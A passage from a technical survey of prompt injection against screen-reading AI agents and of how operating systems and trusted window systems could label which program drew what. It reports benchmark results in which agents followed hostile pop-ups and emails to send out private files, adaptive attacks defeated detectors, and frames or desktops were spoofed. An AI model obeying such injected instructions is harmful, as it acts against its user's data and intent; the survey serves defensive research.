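Zhang, Yu and Yang say their basic defences achieved a reduction of at most 25%, but the largest reduction in their results is slightly higher. The advertisement notice replaced a word that made the pop-up look like a button, so some of the reduction may come from removing that word. The agents still clicked most of the pop-ups that were clearly labelled as advertisements.

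Deleting a pop-up's hostile description from the accessibility tree reduced clicks more than labelling it as an advertisement. On the desktop, the click rate fell from 91.8% to 77.1% with the label and to 68.1% with the description deleted. On the web, it fell from 62.1% to 56.9% with the label and to 42.9% with the description deleted. This supports masking hostile text instead of adding warnings.

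### Instructions in pop-ups, messages and emails

A click on a pop-up may do little harm by itself. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents went on to carry out an attacker's task, such as sending out private files. It has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. The hostile instructions appear in pop-ups on the first three and in ordinary messages on the other two. Three language models judged each run by majority vote.

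Agents confined to a browser were very vulnerable to the pop-ups. GPT-5 attempted the attacker's task in every case on the shopping, travel and news sites, and completed it in 84% to 97% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar results. Two Claude models ran in a different framework, with access to the whole computer and Anthropic's built-in defences. Their highest rate of completing the attacker's task on any platform was 51%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the messaging service.

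Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates partly to those defences, but the two kinds of agent faced different sets of cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable. On the messaging service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the built-in defences, completing 46% of the attacks, compared with 17% in the browser framework.

A defensive system prompt had no significant effect overall. It lowered the rates for some model-platform combinations and raised them for others.

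The agents were worst at recognising attacks in email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about two-thirds of the attacks on the travel and news sites, but fewer than 16% of those in email. A pop-up on a news site looks out of place, whereas an email that asks for something looks ordinary. The user's request also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks when asked to reply to emails, but 17% when asked only to summarise them.

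A label reading "this is an email from a stranger" would be accurate here but might not change much. The agent can already identify the content as email, and the user has asked it to answer people. It needs a way to determine which requests it may act on, which depends on the sender's authority as well as identity.

### Defences that judge by appearance

The pop-ups in VPI-Bench openly state the attacker's task, which makes them easier to detect. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used pop-ups that look like routine requests to sign in, pass a security check or allow notifications. Only the button's destination is hostile, and the screenshot doesn't show that destination.

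The benchmark has 360 pages, half for agents that see only screenshots and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. It combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes: downloading a file, logging in on the attacker's page or granting a permission. The main agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs with the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% with the agent that also received the list.

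The researchers tested 10 defences for the screenshot agent and 11 for the other agent. Some were detectors that inspected the page, one checked each proposed action against the user's request, and others changed the agent's prompt. Most made little difference even against fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knew how the defence worked and could revise a pop-up in up to ten rounds, succeeded in about 92% of runs on average against both kinds of agent.

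That average understates the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences gave little protection to begin with. The largest change was for SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots. When it defended the screenshot agent, fixed attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time. Nearly all its earlier alarms had come from a measure of the image's visual complexity, which need not depend on who made the pop-up.

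Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It then stopped all the fixed attacks. But when they replaced the pop-ups with harmless notices that looked similar, the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of pages for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent, up from 1.1% for both before retraining. The detector had apparently learned to reject pop-ups that looked like the ones in the benchmark.

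A harmless sign-in notice and a hostile one can look identical, so no detector that works only from the picture can tell them apart. The browser can identify where the button leads and which site supplied an advertising frame. A label with this information would distinguish many of the pop-ups in the benchmark from the shop's own notices. It would not help if the attacker had inserted the pop-up into the shop's page itself, which the benchmark also allows for, because the label would then name the shop.

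### How newer models fare

The 2025 studies tested older models, and the largest developers have since greatly reduced the success of such attacks. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still vulnerable to injection in graphical interfaces, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's tests. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

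If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once within 20 attempts more than 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.822²⁰ ≈ 0.98. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was consistently vulnerable to others.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so resistance to injection doesn't simply follow from general ability. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection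 Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 models had average rates between 2.94% and 3.77% in OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in webpages, emails and other material.

These tests use different attacks and count success differently, so their figures don't show a trend over time. They do show that the 86% from the pop-up study is a poor guide to how a leading model behaves in 2026. The 92% from November is still relevant to agents that run on small open models. The attack pages also worked on two others, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

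Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can place the same text on thousands of pages. These newer figures measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions, not whether it heeds a label. A model might resist those instructions by recognising suspicious wording, without using the text's origin.

### What an out-of-band label changes

An out-of-band label largely solves forgery, at least for ordinary software. A web page can draw an orange border or a whole false browser window, but it can't write to a separate record that the compositor or browser sends with the screenshot. Software that reads this record doesn't need to judge whether a border looks right. The protection holds only if the compositor or browser has not been compromised and the record doesn't repeat text chosen by the program it describes, such as a window's title.

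The label could become forgeable again once it reaches the model, which, as David C pointed out, doesn't keep instructions separate from data. If the label arrives as a line of text, a web page can display a similar line that attributes the page to the operating system. The software around the model could still tell the real label from the fake, but the model might not, much as a person might not recognize the imitation browser window.

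A model can still ignore an out-of-band label. The 2024 models clicked most pop-ups marked as advertisements, and it isn't clear that moving the same notice into separate data would have made them more likely to follow it. But software can act on a separate label before the model makes any decision. For example, it could block a click on a region of unknown origin whether or not the model took the label into account. By contrast, only the user can act on a mark meant for human eyes, such as a status bar.

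Even a genuine label can mislead a user who heeds it. Ye and colleagues describe a secure page from one server that contained an image from a second secure server. In their tests, Netscape browsers connected to both servers but showed only the first server's certificate, so a user who checked it would have learned nothing about the second.

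## Window systems that label every window

The borders that Ye and colleagues added to Mozilla only distinguished the browser's own windows from those with web content. Several window systems mark every window on the desktop with a label that the program inside it cannot choose. To do this, the window server, which takes windows from programs and puts them on the screen, must identify the source of each window. It must keep the label attached while the window moves, changes size or opens menus, and show the label where the program can't paint over it.

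Most window servers weren't built to label every window. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces both X and Microsoft Windows back to the Xerox Alto, an early graphical computer whose designers assumed that the programs on a screen would cooperate.

### Labels inherited from processes

Early labelled desktops were for people who handled documents classified at several levels and wanted them all on one screen. In the late 1980s, developers built compartmented mode workstations to MITRE's requirements for such work. The X server was a problem because it was complex and was not designed to keep programs apart.

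Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) built a prototype, Trusted X, that avoided the need to trust the X server. It ran a separate copy of an ordinary X server for each sensitivity level in use and enclosed the copies in a relatively small amount of trusted code. A faulty copy could confuse windows at its own level, but the trusted code separated it from the other copies. The design was intended to meet the Orange Book's class B3.

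Solaris Trusted Extensions brought labelled windows to a commercial operating system. In the examples in *Using Trusted X Window System Interfaces* (2009), a window has the same sensitivity label as the process that owns it, and a program needs a special privilege to raise that label. All windows that descend from a program's top-level window share that window's label, according to Oracle's *Client Windows* (2014), so a dialog box can't have a different label from its parent. Menus and some dialog boxes bypass the window manager, the program that normally frames and places windows. Oracle barred these from taking the keyboard away from another program, since the user might then type into a window with the wrong label.

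Oracle's *Visible Features of Trusted Extensions* (2017) describes a stripe above each title bar that shows the window's label. Another stripe, across the top of the screen, shows the active window's label, and no window can cover this stripe. A special symbol appears in it when the user deals with the trusted computing base, for example to change a password. If one window hides another's label, the user can choose a menu command and point at any visible part of the covered window. The system then displays the label in a box at the centre of the screen, as Oracle's *How to Interactively Display a Window Label* (2017) explains.

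These labels name levels such as PUBLIC or CONFIDENTIAL, not programs. If the mail program and the browser on the example screen both ran at PUBLIC, their stripes would be identical. A script can imitate a password prompt at its own level without breaking any rule about levels. Shapiro and colleagues complain that the work on compartmented workstations hardly addressed hostile programs within a single compartment.

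The rules also fail to protect an agent from untrusted text, because they are designed to keep data secret. Under Trusted Extensions, a process may read data at or below its own level but write only at its own level. This keeps secrets from leaking to lower levels, but it lets a process that handles confidential files read text from a public web page. Biba's strict rule would forbid that read if the page had a lower integrity level than the process.

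### Sessions in EROS

EROS was a research operating system built on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that let their holder use a particular object. Its window server uses them to determine who owns a window:

1. A trusted shell, the program that starts the others, gives an application a capability for a session.
2. The application can create windows only through that capability, so every window belongs to one session.
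3. The application draws into memory that it shares with the server, and the server copies the pixels to the screen.

In a system with several security levels, the shell would also attach a label to each session, and that label would apply to all the session's windows. Sessions can be nested. An application that runs inside another's window still has a private session, so the outer application can't read its keystrokes.

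Shapiro and colleagues set nine design rules, several of which concern isolation. Nothing done in one session should affect or reveal anything in another, and the server should hold no data that two applications can both change. Each click or keystroke goes to exactly one application. Applications may exchange data through the server only after the user takes an action that authorises it.

An X server that receives a request for the clipboard's contents can't determine whether the user permitted it. The EROS server allows a paste only after it directly receives a recognised keystroke or a click in a region that the application has marked for pasting. For a click to count, a special pointer must have been visible over that region for a minimum time. This prevents an application from obtaining a paste by moving the region under the pointer just before the user clicks.

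The prototype broke its rules in a few places. For example, closing a session also closed the sessions nested inside it, and a hostile program could exhaust the server's memory by opening a huge number of windows because the planned quota did not yet exist.

The prototype did not enforce labels. Its server called a function to check whether two windows were allowed to communicate, but the function always returned true. Shapiro and colleagues also had not decided how to display labels for several levels.

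A program can forge a labeled window by drawing a convincing smaller window, with any border label, inside its own. Dimming inactive windows doesn't prevent this, because the program can dim its own background to match. The window server therefore puts a bright border around the whole window receiving keyboard input, not just around any fake window inside it. The server also reserves a band at the bottom of the screen for labels. When a trusted program asks for a password, a translucent red layer covers every other window and the band changes too.

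Transparency remained a problem because a nearly transparent window without a border can catch clicks meant for whatever is beneath it. EROS did not allow top-level windows without borders, so the utility's panel on the example screen would have had a visible edge, but Shapiro and colleagues say that requiring borders only mitigates the problem.

### Labels on request in Nitpicker

Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth presented an even smaller window server, Nitpicker, in 2005. A client program fills a buffer in memory with pixels, and Nitpicker shows parts of that buffer in rectangles on the screen called views. Clients handle their own windows, so Nitpicker needs no code for title bars or menus. An entire X desktop can run as one client, with a separate view for each of its windows.

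Each Nitpicker label starts with the client's trusted name, followed by any text the client has chosen for the view. A hostile utility could call its view "System update", but the utility's own name would still appear first. If another window covers the place where a label would normally go, Nitpicker moves the label to a part of the view that is still visible.

The user sees these labels by pressing the X-ray key, which Nitpicker does not pass on to clients. Nitpicker then labels the views and dims those that don't belong to the client that has keyboard focus. The key resembles a secure attention sequence but doesn't kill any programs, so checking is quick, though the user still has to remember to do it.

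### Coloured frames in Qubes OS

Qubes OS divides a computer into virtual machines called qubes, each with a name and a colour. In one Qubes example, a word processor runs in a blue "work" qube and casual browsing happens in a red "untrusted" one. By default, a privileged domain called dom0 controls the real screen.

Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* explains how a window gets its frame. Programs in a qube draw on a virtual display with no connection to hardware. A helper process in the qube reports each new window to a partner process in dom0, which creates a matching window on the real screen and fetches its pixels from the qube's memory. Each partner process serves one qube, and the system lets it fetch only that qube's memory, so a hostile qube gains nothing by supplying false memory addresses. Dom0's window manager then draws a frame in the qube's colour and puts the qube's name in square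 brackets at the start of the title.

Menus and tooltips again bypass the window manager, so the partner process draws a two-pixel frame just inside their edges. This division of work led to a serious flaw, described in Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 072* (2021). The window manager and the partner process could classify the same window differently, and then neither drew the frame. A hostile qube could draw a false frame in a more trusted colour along the window's inside edge, around a passphrase prompt. A related flaw let a window nested inside a menu cover the menu's genuine frame. The fix blocks most changes to a window's type once the window is visible.

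The fault was in how the frame was drawn. Dom0 still had a separate process for each qube, so it could still identify which qube owned each window. Software that read the owner from dom0 instead of looking for a colour would presumably have received the right answer throughout.

### Fake windows and fake desktops

Even with a perfect frame, a program can draw a picture of another qube's window inside its own. The real frame still surrounds the program's window, but people can overlook it, as they overlooked the real browser window in the study by Jackson and colleagues.

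Qubes users have proposed several remedies. *let domU change the displayed cursor* (john.david.r.smith, 2016) suggested a thin border around the mouse pointer in the colour of the current qube, so that hovering over a fake would expose it. *Qubes OS and colored-border spoofing* (toyotabedzrock, 2016), on the news site LWN, preferred grey stripes or dimmed colours on windows without keyboard focus, once tested with colour-blind users. Both would mark the active window more clearly, as the bright border in EROS does. Both came from forum discussions, and neither was backed by user tests.

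A full-screen window is more dangerous because it has no visible frame. A program showing a film could pretend to leave full-screen mode and draw an entire desktop, including windows in trusted colours. Qubes OS's *How to enter fullscreen mode* gives this as the reason a qube can't take over the screen by default. The user can still enlarge a window through dom0's window manager.

People have looked for ways around the restriction. tshow (2013), in *DRI3000*, another LWN discussion, asked whether a window larger than the screen could hide its own borders. A reader replied that, barring bugs, it couldn't, because a qube's virtual display is smaller than the real one. pixel fairy (2016), in *qubes 3.2rc2 blender can fullscreen when fullscreen is set to false*, reported that a keyboard shortcut still made a program fill the screen. The reply was that the setting exists to stop programs from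 deceiving the user, and someone who asks for full screen knows that one program controls everything visible.

That is true at the moment of asking, but people can forget an hour later. As a further safeguard, dom0 in Qubes handles certain key combinations itself, including the one for switching windows, and never passes them to a qube. A fake desktop can't respond to these keys, so pressing them exposes it. An agent running inside a qube can't perform this test, because its simulated keystrokes stay in the qube. Solaris and EROS don't need this test because they reserve a strip of screen that no program can cover.

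### Labels that depend on the cable

All these systems run their programs on one computer, and their labels are only as reliable as the software that separates those programs. *The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, 2016) describes a design that gives each security domain its own computer and combines their video output in hardware.

A fact sheet from DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, describes the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a device that shows windows from several computers on one screen. Each computer treats the device as its monitor, and the display cable carries data only from the computer to the device. Software on the computer encodes the position and size of every window in the video signal. The device uses these measurements to cut the windows out of the picture, and it draws a border around each one in the colour of its domain.

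A window's colour thus depends on the cable it arrived through. The software that reports the window positions doesn't need to be trustworthy. False positions could make the device cut out the wrong rectangle, but that rectangle would still come from the same computer and receive the same colour. The patent, *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (2016), adds that only the device controls the borders, the mouse pointer and a banner that names the domain receiving keyboard input. The device can also omit any content it hasn't decorated.

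Translucent windows cause less trouble in this design than on an ordinary desktop. Each computer blends its translucent panels with the windows behind them before sending the picture to the device, so each bordered region comes from one domain. Within that domain, a panel is still as hard to separate from the browser beneath it as it is on an ordinary desktop.

The 2016 design required no trusted software. Trustworthy Systems' *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* describes a version in which software controls the hardware and directs keyboard and mouse input. That software runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematical proofs of its correctness.

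### Nineteen of 21 people

Proofs about the device assume that whatever the user types suits the domain that currently has the keyboard. Issa, Murray and Ernst (2018) state this assumption explicitly in *In Search of Perfect Users*. Even perfect isolation cannot protect a secret that someone types into a public window.

In a user study, 21 university students watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video and then carried out 11 tasks on a device that showed a PRIVATE domain in red and a PUBLIC one in light blue. A dummy Facebook account stood in for secret data, and participants had instructions to use it only in the PRIVATE domain.

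The tasks contained two traps, neither of which involved deception. A PUBLIC game offered a Facebook login that participants could skip, so the safe choice was also the easier one. Later they had to type a secret code into "a Notepad document". A PUBLIC document was already open, so the safe choice required opening another. Nineteen participants chose safely both times.

One of the other two participants got both wrong, but had asked the researcher whether the public login window was the right one and been given the wrong answer. The other failed only with the document, and Issa and colleagues suspect that this participant didn't pay attention to the borders and banner. With so few participants, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 30%. Issa and colleagues think the observed rate would probably be too high where security is critical.

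This result looks much better than Filyanov and colleagues' result, but their participants faced a fake application, while the participants in this study faced no deception. Together, the studies suggest that people can follow a label when they have just learned what it means and nothing on the screen contradicts it.

The assumption about the user also applies to an agent that operates the keyboard. If a public page leads the agent to type private text into a public form, the device will deliver the keystrokes as designed.

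### What the labels cost

The amount of trusted code fell sharply. Trusted X had a target of 30,000 lines, the EROS window server has under 4,500, and Nitpicker has about 1,500. Less code is easier to check, but some of the reduction comes from moving work elsewhere. EROS leaves drawing and nearly all font handling to applications and has no built-in remote access, while Nitpicker leaves window management to its clients. The figures also exclude the underlying operating system.

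Qubes, by contrast, kept a full desktop environment in dom0. In a 2020 post, the Qubes project called dom0 "big, bloated and complex" and announced an experimental separate domain for the graphical interface.

| System | What a label identifies | Space on the screen | What users or developers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris Trusted Extensions | Sensitivity level | A stripe on every window and one across the screen | Windows that cover the whole screen |
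| EROS | Session (planned) | Title bars, borders and a band at the bottom | Most existing applications, borderless windows |
| Nitpicker | Client program | A banner, with labels on request | Window management by the server |
| Qubes OS | Qube | A frame and a name in the title | Full screen at a program's request, direct copying between qubes |
| Cross Domain Desktop Compositor | Computer | A border on every window and a banner | Having only one computer |

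Making these systems compatible with existing software was harder than keeping them small. Shapiro and colleagues had trouble getting common applications to run on EROS and were still adapting a standard graphics toolkit. They tested usability informally by having a four-year-old use a paint program. Qubes and Nitpicker can run existing software because they put a whole environment behind one label, but users can't tell the programs inside that environment apart by the label. A Qubes user who wants separate labels for mail and shopping has to keep them in separate qubes and use extra key presses to move text between them.

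Oracle (2020) reports that its commercial product Trusted Extensions no longer supports a multilevel desktop in Solaris 11.4. Another company, Dynamic Systems, offers a replacement called *Trusted Extensions Desktop*, which consists of about 50 software packages.

### What a program reading the screen receives

The designers made these labels for people. An agent may not receive them, because the isolation that makes the labels reliable also hides the labelled screen from ordinary programs. A screenshot taken inside a qube contains only that qube's windows, without frames, because dom0 adds the frames afterwards. On EROS, the isolation rules would keep an ordinary program from seeing any session but its own. A computer attached to the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor sends its picture to the compositor but never receives the combined picture.

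An agent in dom0 could see everything, but running it there would be unsafe because it would have control over the whole machine while reading strangers' emails and reviews. According to the Qubes OS project, even wallpapers can expose dom0 to flaws in image-processing software.

A separate device such as Bigham's HIDAgent could instead capture the combined picture from the compositor's output, including the coloured borders. The model would have to know what each colour meant, find the window border enclosing a piece of text, and ignore any borders drawn inside that border. Thin borders might also be lost if the image were shrunk before it reached the model. For example, halving the width and height of a Qubes screenshot would reduce a menu's two-pixel frame to one pixel.

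Trusted Extensions comes closest to an out-of-band label. A program can query the window server for a window's label and its owner's user ID, and can convert the label to text such as "CONFIDENTIAL". It needs no privileges to query its own windows, although Oracle's *man pages section 3* lists two privileges for the function that retrieves labels. The label data don't depend on what is drawn on the screen. An older edition of *Visible Features of Trusted Extensions* notes that administrators could hide the stripes while the labels stayed in force.

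The function reports on one window at a time and returns no coordinates, so an agent would need other software to work out which pixels in its screenshot belonged to which window, and to do so before anything moved. The browser on the example screen would still have only one label, PUBLIC, covering the Buy button, the review and the advertisement.

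## What mainstream operating systems record about who drew what

Solaris let a program look up a window's sensitivity label, but the label didn't identify the application inside the window. macOS comes closer to what an agent needs because a program can, with the user's permission, find out which application owns each window on the screen. The program gets this information as a list separate from the screenshot and has to match the two itself. The main capture interface in Windows provides less information.

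### The window list on macOS

ScreenCaptureKit is Apple's framework for recording the screen. According to Apple's *SCShareableContent*, a program can request a list of the displays, applications and windows it may capture, or just the windows in front of or behind a given one. Each window's entry includes its title, its owning application, the rectangle it occupies and its layer relative to other windows, as documented in Apple's *SCWindow*.

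On the example screen, the list should have separate entries for the mail window, the browser, the utility's panel and the notification banner. To find which program owns a point, software would look for the frontmost window whose rectangle contains it. The utility couldn't change the resulting program label by drawing something misleading. However, a window's rectangle can cover slightly more than the program draws. If a program draws a round clock in a transparent square window, the corners are also attributed to it, even though only the window behind is visible there.

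An older function, described in Apple's *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo(_:_:)*, returns similar information. Apple's *Required Window List Keys* guarantees each window's bounds, layer, opacity and the process ID of its owner, but not the owner's name. Apple calls generating these entries for system windows "a relatively expensive operation" but gives no figures.

None of this information comes with the picture. Apple's *SCStreamFrameInfo* lists the metadata for each captured frame: the time of display, several scales and rectangles, and the areas that have changed. No field identifies an owner, so the changed areas would show that something had appeared at the top of the screen, but not that the chat program had drawn it. One rectangle does mark a separate layer of content, the Presenter Overlay, which places a speaker's camera picture over a shared screen.

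Matching the list to the picture also depends on timing. A frame comes with its display time, but Apple lists no time for a window's entry. If the chat banner appears after the program fetches the list but before it takes the screenshot, the banner is in the picture but not in the list, and a simple lookup would attribute its text to whatever is underneath.

### Names and signatures

Labels from this list are only as reliable as the way macOS identifies applications. Apple's *SCRunningApplication* provides a process ID, a bundle identifier and a display name. The system assigns the process ID, so a program can't choose it, but a person or a model can't identify the application from that number alone. The developer chooses both the display name and the bundle identifier, a string such as com.example.mail.

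A code signature is better evidence because it can tie a program to a certificate that names its developer. In *trusting the team_id codesign naming scheme?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer called Quinn explains how security software can identify a running program's signer. It finds the code behind the process, gets its signature's certificate chain and reads the signer's name from the first certificate. Quinn expects this to be slow and suggests storing the result for each developer team. ScreenCaptureKit's entries for windows and applications don't include the signer, so an agent's developer would have to add this lookup.

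Software can misidentify an application's developer even from a signature if it checks the wrong part of the application. Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) reports that macOS still largely treated an application as the same trusted one after its main program was replaced by one with an ad hoc signature, which doesn't identify a developer. macOS did detect the change when the new program tried to use stored passwords or private data, and it asked the user again. A label based on the whole application would have named the original developer, while one based on the running program's signature would presumably have shown that the developer was unknown.

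macOS also keeps a kind of origin label for downloaded files. Jacobson and Yancey (2019), in *Advances in macOS Security*, explain that browsers and other participating programs mark such files as quarantined, and that macOS records where they came from. It can then show this information when the user first opens a downloaded application. The record describes how the program reached the computer and doesn't accompany what the program later draws.

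### The user's permission

macOS restricts window lists because they can reveal private information. When Jacobson and Yancey spoke in 2019, a program without screen recording permission could still learn the size, position and owner of every window. It couldn't read the titles of other programs' windows, because some applications put account names or web addresses there.

macOS has since changed how it treats owners at least once. In *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo returns kCGWindowOwnerName for other apps without Screen Recording permission*, a developer reports that macOS 26 hid owners' names from programs without Screen Recording permission, while a beta version of macOS 27 showed them. An Apple engineer replied that Apple doesn't document which fields depend on the permission, so the behaviour may change at any time.

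An agent that takes screenshots needs the permission anyway. Apple's *ScreenCaptureKit* recommends letting people choose what to share through the system's picker. An agent that needs the whole screen and a list of owners would probably skip the picker, and macOS may then show a second alert. The alert, quoted in *help with "App is Requesting to Bypass System Private Window Picker" alert*, lets the user allow direct access for one month. According to an Apple engineer in *MacOS app on Sonoma with xcode Version 16.3 (16E140)*, developers who don't use the picker can't avoid this alert unless they make a screen-sharing app and obtain a special entitlement. People who use an agent that skips the picker may therefore have to renew its access every month.

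ScreenCaptureKit now also runs on iPhones with iOS 27. Apple's documentation lists an iOS version for the frame metadata but none for the window and application entries, so an iPhone app can apparently record the screen but not get the list of window owners.

### Capture on Windows

Windows.Graphics.Capture is a newer Windows capture interface. Microsoft's *Screen capture* describes a process in which the user picks a window or display in a system dialog, and Windows draws a yellow border around it during the capture. The border shows the user that a program is recording, but the program can't use it to identify whose content it is recording. Each frame contains the picture, its size and a timestamp.

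Microsoft's *GraphicsCaptureItem* lists a size and a display name as the only two properties of the object that represents the chosen window. The display name may be the application's title, so the program itself may have written it.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a desktop program can also select a window to capture by its handle, the value Windows uses to refer to it. The handle identifies the window in the picture, but the program must use other parts of Windows to find the process that owns the window and the publisher of that process. Windows can identify a program's publisher, as it does for elevation prompts, but none of the classes in Microsoft's *Windows.Graphics.Capture Namespace* appears to supply that information with a capture.

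### Application identity in Wayland

On Linux, the older X system let any program capture the screen, which Wayland's designers wanted to prevent. *Security in Wayland-Based DEs* (Dodier-Lazaro and Peres, 2014) describes X as giving every program access to any feature with even one legitimate use, and Wayland as denying all programs access to any feature with even one harmful use. At the time, Wayland had not defined interfaces for screenshots and other sensitive operations, partly because of the security implications.

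They proposed a library of about 1,100 lines that a compositor would consult before allowing such an operation. The library's policy files identified a program by its path on disk, such as /usr/bin/example. By default, screenshot requests received a "soft deny", meaning the compositor should refuse but could let the user approve the request through a trusted dialog.

A program's path is harder to fake than its window title if ordinary programs can't write to the folder that contains it. But the path may not distinguish two scripts that run in the same interpreter, because both have the interpreter's path. The proposal used identity to decide which programs could take screenshots, not to label the windows in them, although a compositor would need to identify programs in much the same way to supply origin labels. Dodier-Lazaro and Peres doubted that the many Linux desktop environments would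 ever agree on a single policy.

| | macOS | Windows.Graphics.Capture | Wayland, as proposed in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system tracks | Each window's owner, rectangle, layer and opacity | Each window's surface | Each window's place in the scene graph |
| What comes with a captured frame | Time, scales, rectangles, changed areas | Size and time | Not specified |
| Where a program can find the owners | A separate window list | Outside the capture interface | Not specified |
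| What stands behind a program's name | The developer's choice, with a signature that software can check separately | Possibly only the window's title | The program's path on disk |
| Permission to capture | Screen recording permission, plus an alert if the program bypasses the picker | The user's choice in a system dialog, or a request for access | A policy for each program, with refusal as the default |

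Android, as described earlier, also tracks its windows but merges them before it records the screen.

### A pixel with two owners

Suppose the utility moves its panel over the mail window and sets the panel's opacity to 30%. The compositor then calculates each pixel in the overlap as

C = 0.3 × C(panel) + 0.7 × C(mail).

Suppose a panel with 30% opacity covers a mail window. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a panel pixel of 100 over a mail pixel of 200 gives 30 + 140 = 170. A panel pixel of 30 over a mail pixel of 230 gives 9 + 161, which is also 170. The screenshot contains only the 170, so nobody can work out from that pixel what either program drew.

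A label with room for one owner would have to pick one of the two programs. Choosing the mail program because it contributes 70% of the colour can be wrong. Suppose the panel is clear except for a sentence in black letters at 30% opacity, over a white mail window. The letters appear as a light grey of about 179 against a background of 255, which is faint but readable. The utility wrote the sentence, but the mail program still has the larger share of every pixel in those letters.

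The label therefore needs to list every program that contributed to the pixel. If a second panel at 50% opacity covers the first, the shares become 0.5 for the new panel, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the old one and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the mail window. Following Biba's rule, software could treat the pixel as no more trustworthy than the least trusted of the three. This is safe but can be impractical, because a utility that dims the whole screen at night contributes to every pixel, and software would then trust nothing on the screen more than that utility.

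macOS provides some of the numbers for this calculation. Apple's *kCGWindowAlpha* defines a window's fade level, from 0.0 for fully transparent to 1.0 for fully opaque, so a panel that faded its whole window to 30% would be listed at 0.3. However, a program can also leave the window's level at 1.0 and draw translucent letters inside it. The window list would then suggest that the panel hides the mail window completely.

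### Capturing one window at a time

Software can avoid blended pixels by capturing windows before the compositor combines them. *Take ScreenCaptureKit to the next level* (Yang and Mills, 2022), an Apple conference session, shows how a program can record a single window. The picture contains the window's full content even if other windows cover it or it has moved off the screen. Every pixel then comes from one known window, and the utility's panel doesn't appear.

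A picture of a single window doesn't include its pop-ups or child windows, so an agent that opened a menu might not see it. A program can instead record everything on a display that belongs to one application, including new windows and pop-ups as they appear. It can also record the display without certain applications. Yang and Mills exclude Notification Center to remove notification banners.

They also build a window picker that records every available window as a small live thumbnail, 284 by 182 pixels, five times a second. They describe this as efficient but give no measurements. A model would need much larger pictures to read the text, and it would have to process several of them instead of one screenshot. Microsoft's *GraphicsCaptureSession Class* describes a setting for including secondary windows, so Windows also gives developers some choice about what is captured with the main window.

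A more serious problem is that the agent's clicks still go to the real screen. If the capture leaves out the utility's panel, the agent sees an unobstructed Buy button, but its click may land on the panel. Removing an overlay from the capture can make the agent less safe, unless other software checks what is under the click position just before the agent clicks.

### Windows that show other people's content

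Even a correct record of windows often names a program that did not produce the content:

- **Embedded views.** A mail program may display a message as a small web page inside its own window. The window list names the mail program for all of it. The same is true of a browser window with content from several sites.
- **Remote desktops.** A remote desktop program shows the screen of another computer. That screen may have a dozen windows, but the local system has one window and one owner.
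- **Video.** In a video call, another participant may share a document with instructions in it. The call program drew every pixel, and the text exists only as part of a moving picture.
- **Banners from the system.** On macOS, notification banners belong to Notification Center, as the example from Yang and Mills shows, so the window list wouldn't name the chat program.

Notification Center presumably records which application sent each notification, since users can see the application's name. For a remote desktop, the local system has no record of which remote application drew what. The remote computer would have to send its window list along with the picture, and the agent's computer would have to trust that list.

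### Separate desktops for agents on Windows

Microsoft has taken a coarser approach, limiting which programs share a screen with the agent instead of labelling them. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the agent workspace, an experimental feature that is off by default. An agent in a workspace has its own user account and desktop, with only limited access to activity on the user's desktop. Agents that integrate with Windows this way must be signed by a trusted source.

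On the example screen, the mail window and the chat banner would normally stay on the user's desktop, where the agent wouldn't see them. The utility is harder to exclude. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that an agent can by default use any application installed for all users of the computer, which may include the utility. People can limit this access by installing applications only for certain users or agents.

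If the browser is the only application in the workspace, the agent hardly needs program labels, since almost everything it sees comes from the browser or Windows. But the browser still shows the review and the advertisement next to the shop's own text, and program labels don't distinguish between them. Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations but gives no figures.

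Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced a broader set of tools called Microsoft Execution Containers. Developers specify what an agent may access, and Windows enforces the limits. One option, session isolation, separates the agent's desktop, clipboard and input devices from the user's. Microsoft says this mitigates fake interfaces and injected input. The protection applies between sessions, so a hostile program inside the agent's session could presumably still show the agent a fake dialog.

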